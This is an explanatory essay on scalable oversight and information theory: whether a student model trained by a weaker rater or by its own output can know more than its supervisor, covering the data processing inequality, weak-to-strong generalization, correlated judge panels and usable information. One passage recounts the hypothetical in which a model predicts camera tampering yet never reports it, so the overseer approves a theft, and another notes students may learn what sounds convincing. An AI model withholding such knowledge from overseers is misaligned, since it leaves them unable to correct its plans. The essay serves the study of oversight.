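# Can a Supervised Model Know More Than Its Supervisor? Information Limits and Limited Computation

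## What it means to know more than one's supervisor

In machine learning, a supervisor is whatever supplies the labels, judgements or checks used to train or assess a model. It can be a person, another model, or a program such as a set of automatic tests. The model being trained is the student. For a long time, the supervisor was nearly always more capable than the student. For example, people labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and a program learned to label them almost as well. Large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, have reversed this in many subjects, and people now train and grade models on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Whether a student can learn to know more than its supervisor this way depends partly on evidence and partly on what "knowing" and "information" mean.

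### A rater who cannot solve the question

Suppose a company wants its model to answer chemistry questions well, and hires a rater who remembers a little chemistry from school. The rater reads a question about the yield of a reaction and two answers from the model. The rater can't work out the yield, so they pick the answer that looks better because it names the reagents and its arithmetic seems to add up. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) described it as the main way of steering models at the time. In the paper's own example, which is even harder to judge, an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code, and a person has to decide whether the code is safe to run and does what the user wanted.

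The training signal is everything that passes from the rater to the student model. Here it is only one preference per pair of answers; elsewhere it may consist of labels, numerical rewards or written critiques. The student also has side information, which is whatever it gets from other sources. Most of that comes from pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including chemistry textbooks and plenty of text that gets chemistry wrong. The rater's preferences are used later, in fine-tuning, which adapts the pretrained model to a task or a manner of answering. The question is side information too. The rater also reads it, but the student may be able to get more out of it.

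Burns and colleagues point out that such a signal could affect the student in two ways. The student could learn to imitate the rater, mistakes included, since that is what the training rewards. Or the preferences could elicit what the student already learned in pretraining, in which case the rater doesn't have to teach any chemistry and only has to make answering correctly the behaviour that training favours. Nothing in the set-up guarantees the second outcome.

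Research on this kind of supervision is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two slightly different definitions. Amodei and colleagues ��defined the problem in 2016 as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More time would solve the 2016 problem for a rater with a thousand easy answers to check, but it would help the chemistry rater much less, because that rater has the 2022 problem. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of this research uses oversight to produce training signals, so a wrong judgement can affect the next version of a model as well as misgrade the current one. The methods remain mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits*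 reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Counting in bits

The argument that a student can't know more than its sources comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome $x$ has probability $P(x)$, its surprise is $\log_2 1/P(x)$, and the entropy $H(X)$ is the average surprise over all outcomes, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a two-headed coin has none, and a draw from eight equally likely cards has three. In practical terms, entropy is a lower limit on the average length of a message that tells someone the outcome, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation in its introduction to the subject.

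Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known.

The rater supplies an example. Take 200 answers, of which 100 are right and 100 wrong, and let the rater approve or reject each one. Before the verdict, the uncertainty about any single answer is one bit. Say the rater approves 75 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 75% chance of being right, a rejected one has a 25% chance, and in both cases the remaining uncertainty is

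$$0.75 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.75} + 0.25 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.25} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

The verdict of a rater who is right three times in four therefore carries about 0.19 bits about the truth, less than a fifth of the one bit there was to learn. A rater who is right nine times in ten provides about 0.53 bits. A rater who is always wrong provides the full bit, because anyone who knew this could reverse each verdict. So a student could in principle be more accurate than its supervisor without having more information.

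### An unseen coin and a published number

Mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computation could learn about $X$ from $Y$, so it does not reflect how hard it is to infer $X$ from $Y$.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a closed room, looks at the result and tells nobody. The result has one bit of uncertainty for anyone outside, and nothing outside the room has any mutual information with it. No amount of intelligence or computation would help someone outside guess correctly more than half the time on average, because they lack the necessary information.

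Only one pair of prime numbers multiplies to give 1591, so someone who has seen the number has no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, about which primes they are. Most people still can't name them straight away, and with larger numbers finding the primes can take an enormous amount of computation. RSA Laboratories, a security company's research arm, published a 260-digit number called RSA-260 for a factoring contest that it opened in 1991. Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored it in September 2026, a record that Hall covered in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor. The digits of RSA-260 had always determined its factors, but finding them required this work and the machines and methods that made it practical.

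In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure, even though AI agents had found cheaper attacks on the older 1024-bit keys. Yet by Shannon's measure, a public 2048-bit key contains complete information about its two secret primes, about two thousand bits. An attacker can't use that information without a practical way to compute the primes from the key.

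Most questions that a supervisor puts to a model lie somewhere between the coin and the published number. Finding out whether a million-line program contains a security hole is mostly like factoring, because the code is all there and somebody has to do the work of reading it. Whether the program does what the user had in mind is different if the user never said, since part of the answer may be as far out of reach as the coin. In chemistry, the yield that theory predicts can be calculated, but to know the yield that one particular flask gave last Tuesday, someone has to have measured it. A rater who is stuck may not be able to tell whether more time or a better method would answer the question, or whether it needs a new source of information.

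### Holding, computing and reporting

"The model knows the answer" can mean at least three things, and arguments about supervision go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the model *holds* the answer, meaning that its parameters and input together determine the answer, whether or not the model can make use of them. This is close to the standard definition of knowledge in formal logic, which Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* sets out before discussing its defects. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every world the agent considers possible. No possible world contains a different factorization of 1591, so on this definition everybody knows the factors, as well as every theorem that follows from what they know. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. The definition suits only an observer with unlimited computation.

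A stronger claim is that the model can *compute* the answer within some budget of time, memory or written reasoning. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to show why the budget matters. Most people can quickly check that 43 × 37 is 1591, for instance by computing 40² − 3². The same people get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson also discusses the largest known prime, which in 2011 was $2^{43112609} - 1$. The phrase "the first prime larger than that one" picks out exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it. But nobody claims the record with that phrase, because nobody has an efficient method that provably finds the number's digits. Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowing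 is having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable amount of time.

Halpern and Pucella describe algorithmic knowledge, a formal version of this distinction between the information an agent holds and what it can compute. The agent has a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a statement, and it knows exactly those statements for which the procedure returns "Yes". If the procedure is sound, it returns "Yes" only for statements that are true in every world the agent considers possible. The agent therefore holds whatever it can compute, but it often can't compute everything it holds. Language models fit this picture imperfectly because they also assert false things, so their procedure isn't sound. One correct answer may be a lucky guess, so any claim about what a model can compute has to rest on many questions.

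Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turn the distinction into a test for facts from Wikipedia. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it supplies the fact correctly more than half the time in at least one setting that closely resembles the original article. It *knows* the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four differently worded questions, two of which reverse the direction of the other two (for example, from a club to the band that first played there, and from the band to the club). They run the knowledge test with and without "thinking", or letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which amounts to varying the budget. Their test of encoding is itself a small computation under very favourable conditions. That seems hard to avoid, at least when a tester sees only a model's answers, because the tester can then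 show that a model encodes a fact only by getting the model to produce it.

For a supervisor, the most important claim is that the model reports the answer when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a hypothetical example to illustrate how this can fail. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among complicated plans, and a model predicts what the security camera will show after each plan. Suppose one plan lets a thief tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. To predict that image correctly, the model must in some way take the tampering into account. But it never reports the tampering to the person watching the screen, who sees a diamond and approves the plan.

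A model's report can be false even when the model hides nothing. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, where a model reports what it believes, from truthfulness, where the report is true. An honest student with false beliefs about chemistry will mislead its rater by reporting them.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) also measures the gap between what a model knows internally and what it expresses. It defines knowledge relative to a scoring method, a rule that uses the model to score each candidate answer. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two phrasings of "Paris" and three wrong cities make six pairs, so a method that ranks five of them correctly gets 5/6. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal computations.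 If the internal scores rank answers better than any method based on the output probabilities, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

### Why improvement looks impossible

A student can therefore surpass its supervisor by holding more information, computing more or reporting more, and two common kinds of training seem to produce some of these gains. In weak supervision, a student learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor and sometimes outperforms it. In self-training, a model has no separate supervisor. It writes answers, scores or criticizes them, and trains on the ones it rates highest, which also sometimes produces a better model.

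Under the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with its source. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting puzzle. Self-training cannot "create information that is not already in the model", so it is unclear why it should produce a more capable model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) makes the same point about models that write their own training data over many rounds. Each round's information about the skill being trained comes from the previous round, unless outside data or an outside check enters the loop.

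Improvement is harder to explain in self-training than in weak supervision. A student that does better than its weak labels may be drawing on pretraining, which the supervisor didn't control, but a model that trains on its own output has no second source. Huang and colleagues propose that the improvement is computational rather than statistical. In their account, which they call sharpening, the model can already produce good answers, but only with a lot of computation, and training reduces the computation needed. Finzi and colleagues raise a related difficulty with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level using only the rules and games against itself. The rules fit on a page, yet it would be strange to say that the program learned nothing beyond them.

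If the computational explanation is right, self-training should be able to help with questions that resemble factoring, but no amount of it should help predict the coin flip.

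## What the data processing inequality forbids

The coin in the closed room is an extreme case of the data processing inequality, which also covers partial information. Processing a noisy report can preserve or lose its information about the world, but can't add to it. Applying this to a student and a supervisor requires first specifying what depends on what, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that description.

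### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $W$ be the part of the world that the training is about, such as the correct answers to a list of chemistry questions. Let $S$ be everything the supervisor has to go on, $D$ the training signal, and $M$ the student's parameters after training. Suppose these form a chain:

$$W \to S \to D \to M.$$

Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so for someone who already knows $D$, finding out $W$ or $S$ as well would not help to predict $M$. The inequality for such a chain is

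$$I(W;M) \le I(W;D) \le I(W;S).$$

The proof, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, sets out for students, takes only a few lines. It uses the chain rule, by which the information that $D$ and $M$ jointly give about $W$ is the same whichever of them one counts first:

$$I(W;D,M) = I(W;D) + I(W;M \mid D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D \mid M).$$

Here $I(W;M \mid D)$ is the information that $M$ gives about $W$ to someone who already knows $D$. In a Markov chain it is zero, so

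$$I(W;M) = I(W;D) - I(W;D \mid M).$$

Mutual information is never negative, which proves the first half of the inequality. The same steps applied to $W$, $S$ and $D$ prove the second half.

The subtracted term is the relevant information in the training signal that the student lost. It can be zero even when the student keeps much less than the full signal. In one of Tulsiani's exercises, someone repeatedly tosses a coin that has one of two known biases. The number of heads contains as much information about the bias as the whole sequence of tosses, so discarding the order loses none of that information.

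The first arrow assumes very little, since the supervisor may know a lot about $W$ or almost nothing. The second arrow requires all information about $W$ in the training signal to come through the supervisor. That fails if, for example, a laboratory adds measured yields to the rater's verdicts. The third arrow is the least realistic for a language model, because it requires the student to learn about $W$ from the training signal alone, with no relevant pretraining and no informative questions to read.

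*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) shows that random starting parameters and random sampling preserve the Markov chain, and therefore the bound, as long as the randomness is independent of $W$. The student's size and the training algorithm don't change the bound either.

### Eleven noisy labels

If yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, and a supervisor labels it wrongly 30% of the time in either case, one label carries about 0.12 bits about the truth, by the same calculation as for the chemistry rater. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which concerns medical images labelled by AI models, uses this kind of figure to convert between weak labels and correct ones. At 0.12 bits each, matching the information in one correct label would take at least eight or nine weak labels, assuming their errors are independent.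 *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) proves that noisy labels carry strictly less information than clean ones unless the noise leaves the labels unchanged or swaps them consistently, as the rater who is always wrong does.

Now suppose the student gets 11 such labels for the same question and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six labels are wrong, which has probability

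$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{11-k} \approx 0.08.$$

If all 11 labels repeat one person's error, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

| What the student receives | Information about the truth | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.12 bits | 30% |
| 11 independent labels | 0.71 bits | 8% |
| Only the majority verdict of those 11 | 0.60 bits | 8% |
| 11 copies of one label | 0.12 bits | 30% |

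So a student can be far more accurate than any label it trained on without violating the theorem. It learns from all 11 labels, which together carry 0.71 bits. (This is less than 11 times 0.12, or about 1.3 bits, because there is only one bit to learn and the labels carry overlapping information.) Replacing the 11 labels with their majority verdict loses about a tenth of a bit, because votes of 11 to 0 and 6 to 5 then look the same. Passing on the number of yes votes would lose no information.

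Fano's inequality converts this bound, which is in bits, into a minimum error rate. The independent labels leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so no method of guessing from them can have an error rate below about 5%. The best method here, majority vote, is wrong about 8% of the time. With 11 copies, Fano's limit is the full 30%, so a cleverer student would do no better.

By the second half of the theorem, if the training signal carries 0.71 bits, the supervisor must have held at least that much. With 11 separate raters, the information was spread among them. If one rater instead labelled the question 11 times with independent errors, that rater must have held more information than any single verdict carried, and the errors were slips of attention or memory. A rater who misunderstands the chemistry will probably make the same mistake every time, and repetition won't help. Students that outperform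 a pool of noisy teachers by averaging out their mistakes therefore need those mistakes to be uncorrelated, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states.

Panels of different language models can behave much like the 11 copies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, much like the supervisor in the example. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been about 94% accurate, but the panel's vote was only 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In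 a simulation that allowed some pairs to be harder than others, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

One way to express such dependence is an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so nine judges counted as about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

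Judges can become more accurate without becoming more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models came from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

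Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. As Hossain and colleagues note, the effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

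### What the student already has

Let $P$ be the student's side information, including its pretrained parameters and the text of the questions. The student's final state now depends on the training signal and on $P$, so the chain becomes $W \to (D,P) \to M$. The same proof gives

$$I(W;M) \le I(W;D,P) = I(W;P) + I(W;D \mid P).$$

The supervisor's information $I(W;S)$ no longer limits the student. If pretraining or the questions contain information about $W$ that the supervisor lacks, the student can end up with more information about $W$ than the supervisor has.

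An artificial example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are 1,000 statements, each equally likely to be true or false. Pretraining has taught the student to sort them perfectly into a true pile and a false pile, but not which pile is which. The student is missing exactly one bit out of 1,000, yet it can only guess whether any single statement is true. The supervisor then labels 11 of the statements, each with an independent 30% chance of error. The student picks the assignment of "true" and "false" to the piles that agrees with most of the labels. By the earlier calculation, it picks correctly about 92% of the time, in which case it classifies all 1,000 statements correctly.

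The labels added only 0.71 bits to the 999 that the student already had. A supervisor who judged all 1,000 statements at 70% accuracy would have about 119 bits. Neither the piles nor the labels would have been much use alone. Tulsiani gives a starker case, in which two variables each carry no information about a third but together determine it. The example illustrates the hope that weak supervision can elicit what a model learned in pretraining. It also shows how such training can fail, because in the other 8% of cases the student is wrong about every statement.

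Real pretraining doesn't cleanly separate true statements from false ones. It may also have taught the student which statements sound convincing to people, which would give it a second way to sort them. If the supervisor's errors follow what sounds convincing, the labels will fit this second sorting better than sorting by truth. More labels would then make the student less accurate, because they would be stronger evidence for the wrong sorting.

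A November 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *weak to strong generalization*, compares the good case to a student learning from a textbook full of typos. The student considers only grammatical sentences and can't predict the typos, so it learns roughly what a corrected textbook would have taught. The post expects this to fail when the gap between student and supervisor is large enough, because a strong enough student can also learn the pattern of errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise argues that the structures a model forms in pretraining determine whether it corrects a weak supervisor's errors or copies them. The corrected bound allows both outcomes because it limits only how much information about $W$ the student can have. Which sorting the student adopts depends on how it learns.

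### Training on one's own output

In self-training, the model's earlier version takes the place of the supervisor. Let $M_t$ be the model after round $t$, and $D_t$ the training data that it writes for the next round. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* treats the next model as a product of those data alone. The version in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* is more general, because it lets the update start from the old parameters as well:

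$$W \to M_t \to (M_t, D_t) \to M_{t+1}.$$

The derivation assumes that neither the writing of the data nor the training uses any signal about $W$ except what is already in $M_t$. In practice this means no outside data and no independent check on the answers. The model may still sample at random, score its own answers, or take a majority vote among them, since all of these use only $M_t$ and unrelated randomness. The theorem then gives

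$$I(W;M_{t+1}) \le I(W;M_t) + I(W;D_t \mid M_t) = I(W;M_t).$$

The middle term $I(W;D_t \mid M_t)$ is zero because the data contain no information about $W$ beyond what is in the model that generated them. Repeating the argument shows that no later model can have more information about $W$ than the first one. Pretraining does not change this, because the first model's parameters already include what was learned in pretraining.

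The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so it doesn't by itself predict that models deteriorate. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains to imitate its own output perfectly. If the old model has output distribution $Q$ and the new one $R$, the average training loss is

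$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R),$$

where the second term measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

Losses arise when the samples are finite. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation consists of $N$ samples from the one before, and a standard measure of diversity loses an average of $1/N$ of its value per generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity would remain after 100 generations. Rare outcomes disappear by chance, and nothing in the loop brings them back. A neural network with filters and a changing training objective is much more complicated, so the figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

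An outside signal changes the bound. If $E$ is that signal, then

$$I(W;M_{t+1}) \le I(W;M_t) + I(W;E \mid M_t),$$

and the last term can be positive. Li and colleagues call a loop with such a signal information-open. Their examples include fresh human data, environments, program tests and a judge that stays fixed while the student changes. A judge that trains on the loop's own output gradually stops being an outside signal. In their own work, one judge trained repeatedly on its previous verdicts became steadily harsher towards an unchanged set of responses, until it rejected nearly all of them.

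A judge can let later versions know more about $W$ than the first model did only if it has learned something about $W$ that the first model didn't have. Keeping the judge fixed isn't enough. If the judge is a frozen copy of the first model, it can restore information that later versions have lost, but everything in the loop still comes from the first model, so no version can have more information about $W$ than the first model had.

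The outside signal can be a small and shrinking part of the training. Zenil and colleagues study a loop in which each new distribution mixes the current one with a fixed outside reference. They reject as too strong the claim that the outside share must stay above some minimum. In this model, the gap between the model and the reference shrinks to zero if and only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. This happens when the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... in successive rounds. If they fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the gap only approaches half its original size.

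### When no information is missing

All these bounds assume that $W$ is uncertain even to an observer with unlimited computation. In mathematics it often isn't, as with the prime factors of 1591. If we treat the question as given, every mutual information with the answer is zero and the closed-loop bound reduces to $0 \le 0$, which holds whether or not the student can factor the number. If we instead count the question as side information, it carries all the information about the answer, so the upper limit is as high as it can be. Either way, the theorem doesn't restrict what training can achieve.

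Chess is similar, because the rules determine the best move in every position. Finzi and colleagues set AlphaZero, the self-taught game player, against a related bound. For any fixed function $f$,

$$H(f(X)) \le H(X),$$

so a deterministic computation can't produce more entropy than it started with. Yet running AlphaZero's short program yields megabytes of learned parameters and new ideas about openings and tactics. The same inequality covers the text that a language model writes for training, since the sampling normally uses a pseudorandom number generator, itself a deterministic program. Finzi and colleagues conclude that whatever AlphaZero gained, it wasn't Shannon information, and they trace the paradox to the assumption of unlimited computation.

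Proof checkers complicate the distinction between open and closed loops. Li and colleagues list them among the outside signals that make a loop open, but a proof checker is a fixed program. If the model has the checker's rules and the statement to be proved, an observer with unlimited computation could work out every verdict in advance, so the verdicts would add zero bits. The loop would then be closed by the formal criterion, even though Li and colleagues credit checkers with some of the largest gains in mathematical reasoning. The checker would be contributing reliable computation rather than new information, which a laboratory measurement can provide.

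Limited training data can have a similar effect to limited computation. Engineers often clean up images before classifying them, even though the theorem implies that this can't add any information about the class. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves that such processing can improve a classifier that learns from a finite number of examples, even one that would reach the best possible accuracy with unlimited examples. The improvement comes from the classifier needing fewer examples to learn from cleaned images.

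Zenil and colleagues separate the global limit from what a finite procedure can reach with a small search problem. A list has $n$ positions, and a single 1 sits at a random position $M$ (here the unknown position, not a model) among zeros. The whole list determines $M$, so it carries $\log_2 n$ bits about it. A learner who can inspect only the first $b$ positions gets

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b) \text{ bits}$$

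on average, for $b < n$. With 1,024 positions, the full list carries 10 bits. Inspecting half of it yields 5.5 on average. Half the time the learner finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits, and otherwise the learner only rules out half the positions, which is worth one bit. The list never changes, but a larger budget gets more out of it.

They generalise this to any set of procedures $\mathcal{F}_b$ that a learner can run within a budget $b$. In the notation used above for the student, the accessible information is the most that any of these procedures can extract about $W$ from the training signal $D$ and the side information $P$:

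$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}_b} I\bigl(W; f(D,P)\bigr) \le I(W;D,P).$$

If a larger budget adds procedures without removing any, the left side can rise or stay the same, but it cannot exceed the right side. New observations can raise the right side. The data processing inequality therefore allows a self-training loop to improve without outside signals by making more of its existing information accessible.

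The definition is less useful for judging whether a particular loop will improve, because it refers to the best procedure within the budget, which training may never find. Zenil and colleagues offer it as a working device, not a new universal measure of information. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show which of two methods is better when both start from the same evidence, because both have the same upper limit but may reach very different fractions of it.

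## Usable information for a limited observer

Zenil and colleagues define accessible information by what a learner can extract within a budget, but they still measure the result in Shannon's terms. A procedure that copies an encrypted message would therefore count as extracting everything in it, since someone with unlimited computation could decrypt the copy. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by measuring how well a limited observer can predict.

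### Information as better prediction

Suppose an observer has to predict $Y$, such as whether a chemistry answer is right, and may look at an input $X$, such as the answer itself. The observer states a probability for each possible outcome. If the observer assigned probability $q$ to the actual outcome, the loss is $\log_2(1/q)$. This is 1 bit when $q$ is 50%, 0.32 bits when it is 80% and 3.3 bits when it is 10%.

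The observer can use only a certain set of predictors, the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$. Each predictor $f$ in the family turns an input $x$ into probabilities $f[x]$, and it can also make a prediction $f[\varnothing]$ with no input. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\bigr].$$

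Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement in predicting $Y$ that the input $X$ makes possible. Xu and colleagues write it as $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ and calculate it by taking the observer's uncertainty without the input, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$, and subtracting the uncertainty that remains with it, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

The family could be all linear models, all neural networks with a given architecture, or all programs that finish within a certain time. Xu and colleagues require only that the observer be able to ignore the input. If a predictor in the family outputs certain probabilities for one input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for every input. This requirement ensures that usable information can't be negative. Usable information is zero for every family if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, so the coin in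 the closed room is as unpredictable by this measure as by Shannon's.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the best one outputs the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. For a particular family of linear predictors, usable information equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

A restricted family can't get more than the mutual information out of an input, as long as it contains the best guess available without the input. A family that lacks this guess can exceed that limit. For example, suppose an observer may say only "90% yes" or "90% no" to an even yes-or-no question. Being told the answer gives this observer 1.58 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit, because the observer couldn't say "50%" before being told.

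### The XOR of two bits

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but $A$ and $B$ together determine it, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about $Y$.

Now limit the observer to logistic regression, which computes a score $s(a,b) = w_0 + w_1 a + w_2 b$ and predicts $Y=1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Since the score simply adds up a contribution from each bit, any choice of weights gives

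$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

Good predictions would need low scores on the left and high scores on the right. To see that the bits don't help at all, let $\ell(s) = \log_2(1+e^{s})$, which is the loss when $Y=0$; the loss when $Y=1$ is $\ell(-s)$. The average loss over the four equally likely cases is

$$\tfrac14\bigl[\ell(s_{00}) + \ell(s_{11}) + \ell(-s_{01}) + \ell(-s_{10})\bigr] \;\ge\; \ell\!\left(\frac{s_{00}+s_{11}-s_{01}-s_{10}}{4}\right) = \ell(0) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

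The inequality holds because the graph of $\ell$ curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. An observer who ignores the bits and always says 50% also loses 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

Next, give the observer the product $AB$ as a third feature. The score

$$s = c\,(2a + 2b - 4ab - 1)$$

equals $c$ whenever the XOR is 1 and $-c$ whenever it is 0. The loss is then $\log_2(1+e^{-c})$ in every case, which is about 0.01 bits for $c=5$ and approaches zero as $c$ grows. The usable information has risen to 1 bit.

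| Input | Shannon information about the XOR | Usable information for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $AB$ only | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| $A$, $B$ and $AB$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Replacing the two bits with their product loses more than two thirds of the Shannon information, but this observer can predict better from the product than from the original bits.

An observer with zero usable information can still beat chance accuracy. Logistic regression on $A$ and $B$ can compute OR, which agrees with XOR in three of the four cases, so the answer it gives the higher probability can be right 75% of the time. Its average loss still can't fall below 1 bit, because any total reduction in loss on those three cases is matched or exceeded by the increase on the fourth. The result therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the family.

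### Computation the observer can't do

The product $AB$ adds a whole bit for an observer who already has $A$ and $B$, even though it is computed from them. The proof of the data processing inequality breaks down at exactly this point. It relies on $I(W;M \mid D)$ being zero when $M$ depends on the world only through $D$. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the corresponding quantity for a limited observer,

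$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to W \mid D) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(W \mid D) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(W \mid D, M),$$

and this can be positive.

Processing helps only if the observer couldn't have done it unaided. If the family already includes every predictor that applies the processing step and then predicts from the result, applying the step for the observer adds no usable information. Logistic regression benefits from being given the product of its inputs because it can't multiply them. Similarly, a student can increase a supervisor's usable information by supplying intermediate steps that the supervisor couldn't have found, and a debate between models could do this for a judge.

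Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. For predictors that process ordinary language, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information about those plans, but decryption makes the information usable.

Mutual information is symmetric, but usable information can depend on direction. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be infeasible. Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert are called one-way functions. For an observer limited to efficient programs, the input of such a function provides complete usable information about the output, while the output provides less about the input. Xu and colleagues say the output provides much less, but how much less depends on the function. A one-way function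 only has to prevent efficient recovery of a complete input, so its output could still directly reveal half of the input's digits.

This asymmetry affects how amounts of information add up. In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a pair is the same whichever item comes first:

$$H(X) + H(Z \mid X) = H(Z) + H(X \mid Z).$$

Let $X$ be a random string of $n$ bits, and let $Z$ be the output of a one-way function that scrambles $n$-bit strings and never gives two of them the same output. The pair contains $n$ bits of Shannon information, whichever string is seen first. An efficient observer who sees $X$ first starts with $n$ bits of uncertainty about $X$ and then has none about $Z$, because computing $Z$ from $X$ is easy. One who sees $Z$ first also starts with $n$ bits of uncertainty, but still can't work out $X$, so the total is more than $n$. Language models show a milder version of this effect.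 Finzi and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned English better from left to right than in reverse, although the text has the same Shannon information in both directions.

### Pseudorandomness and knowledge

Cryptographers began to define information relative to a limited observer in the early 1980s. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses with more than negligible success. Finzi and colleagues credit this definition to Blum and Micali's 1982 work, and an equivalent one to Andrew Yao in the same year. Yao's definition requires that no efficient program, given the sequence so far, can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

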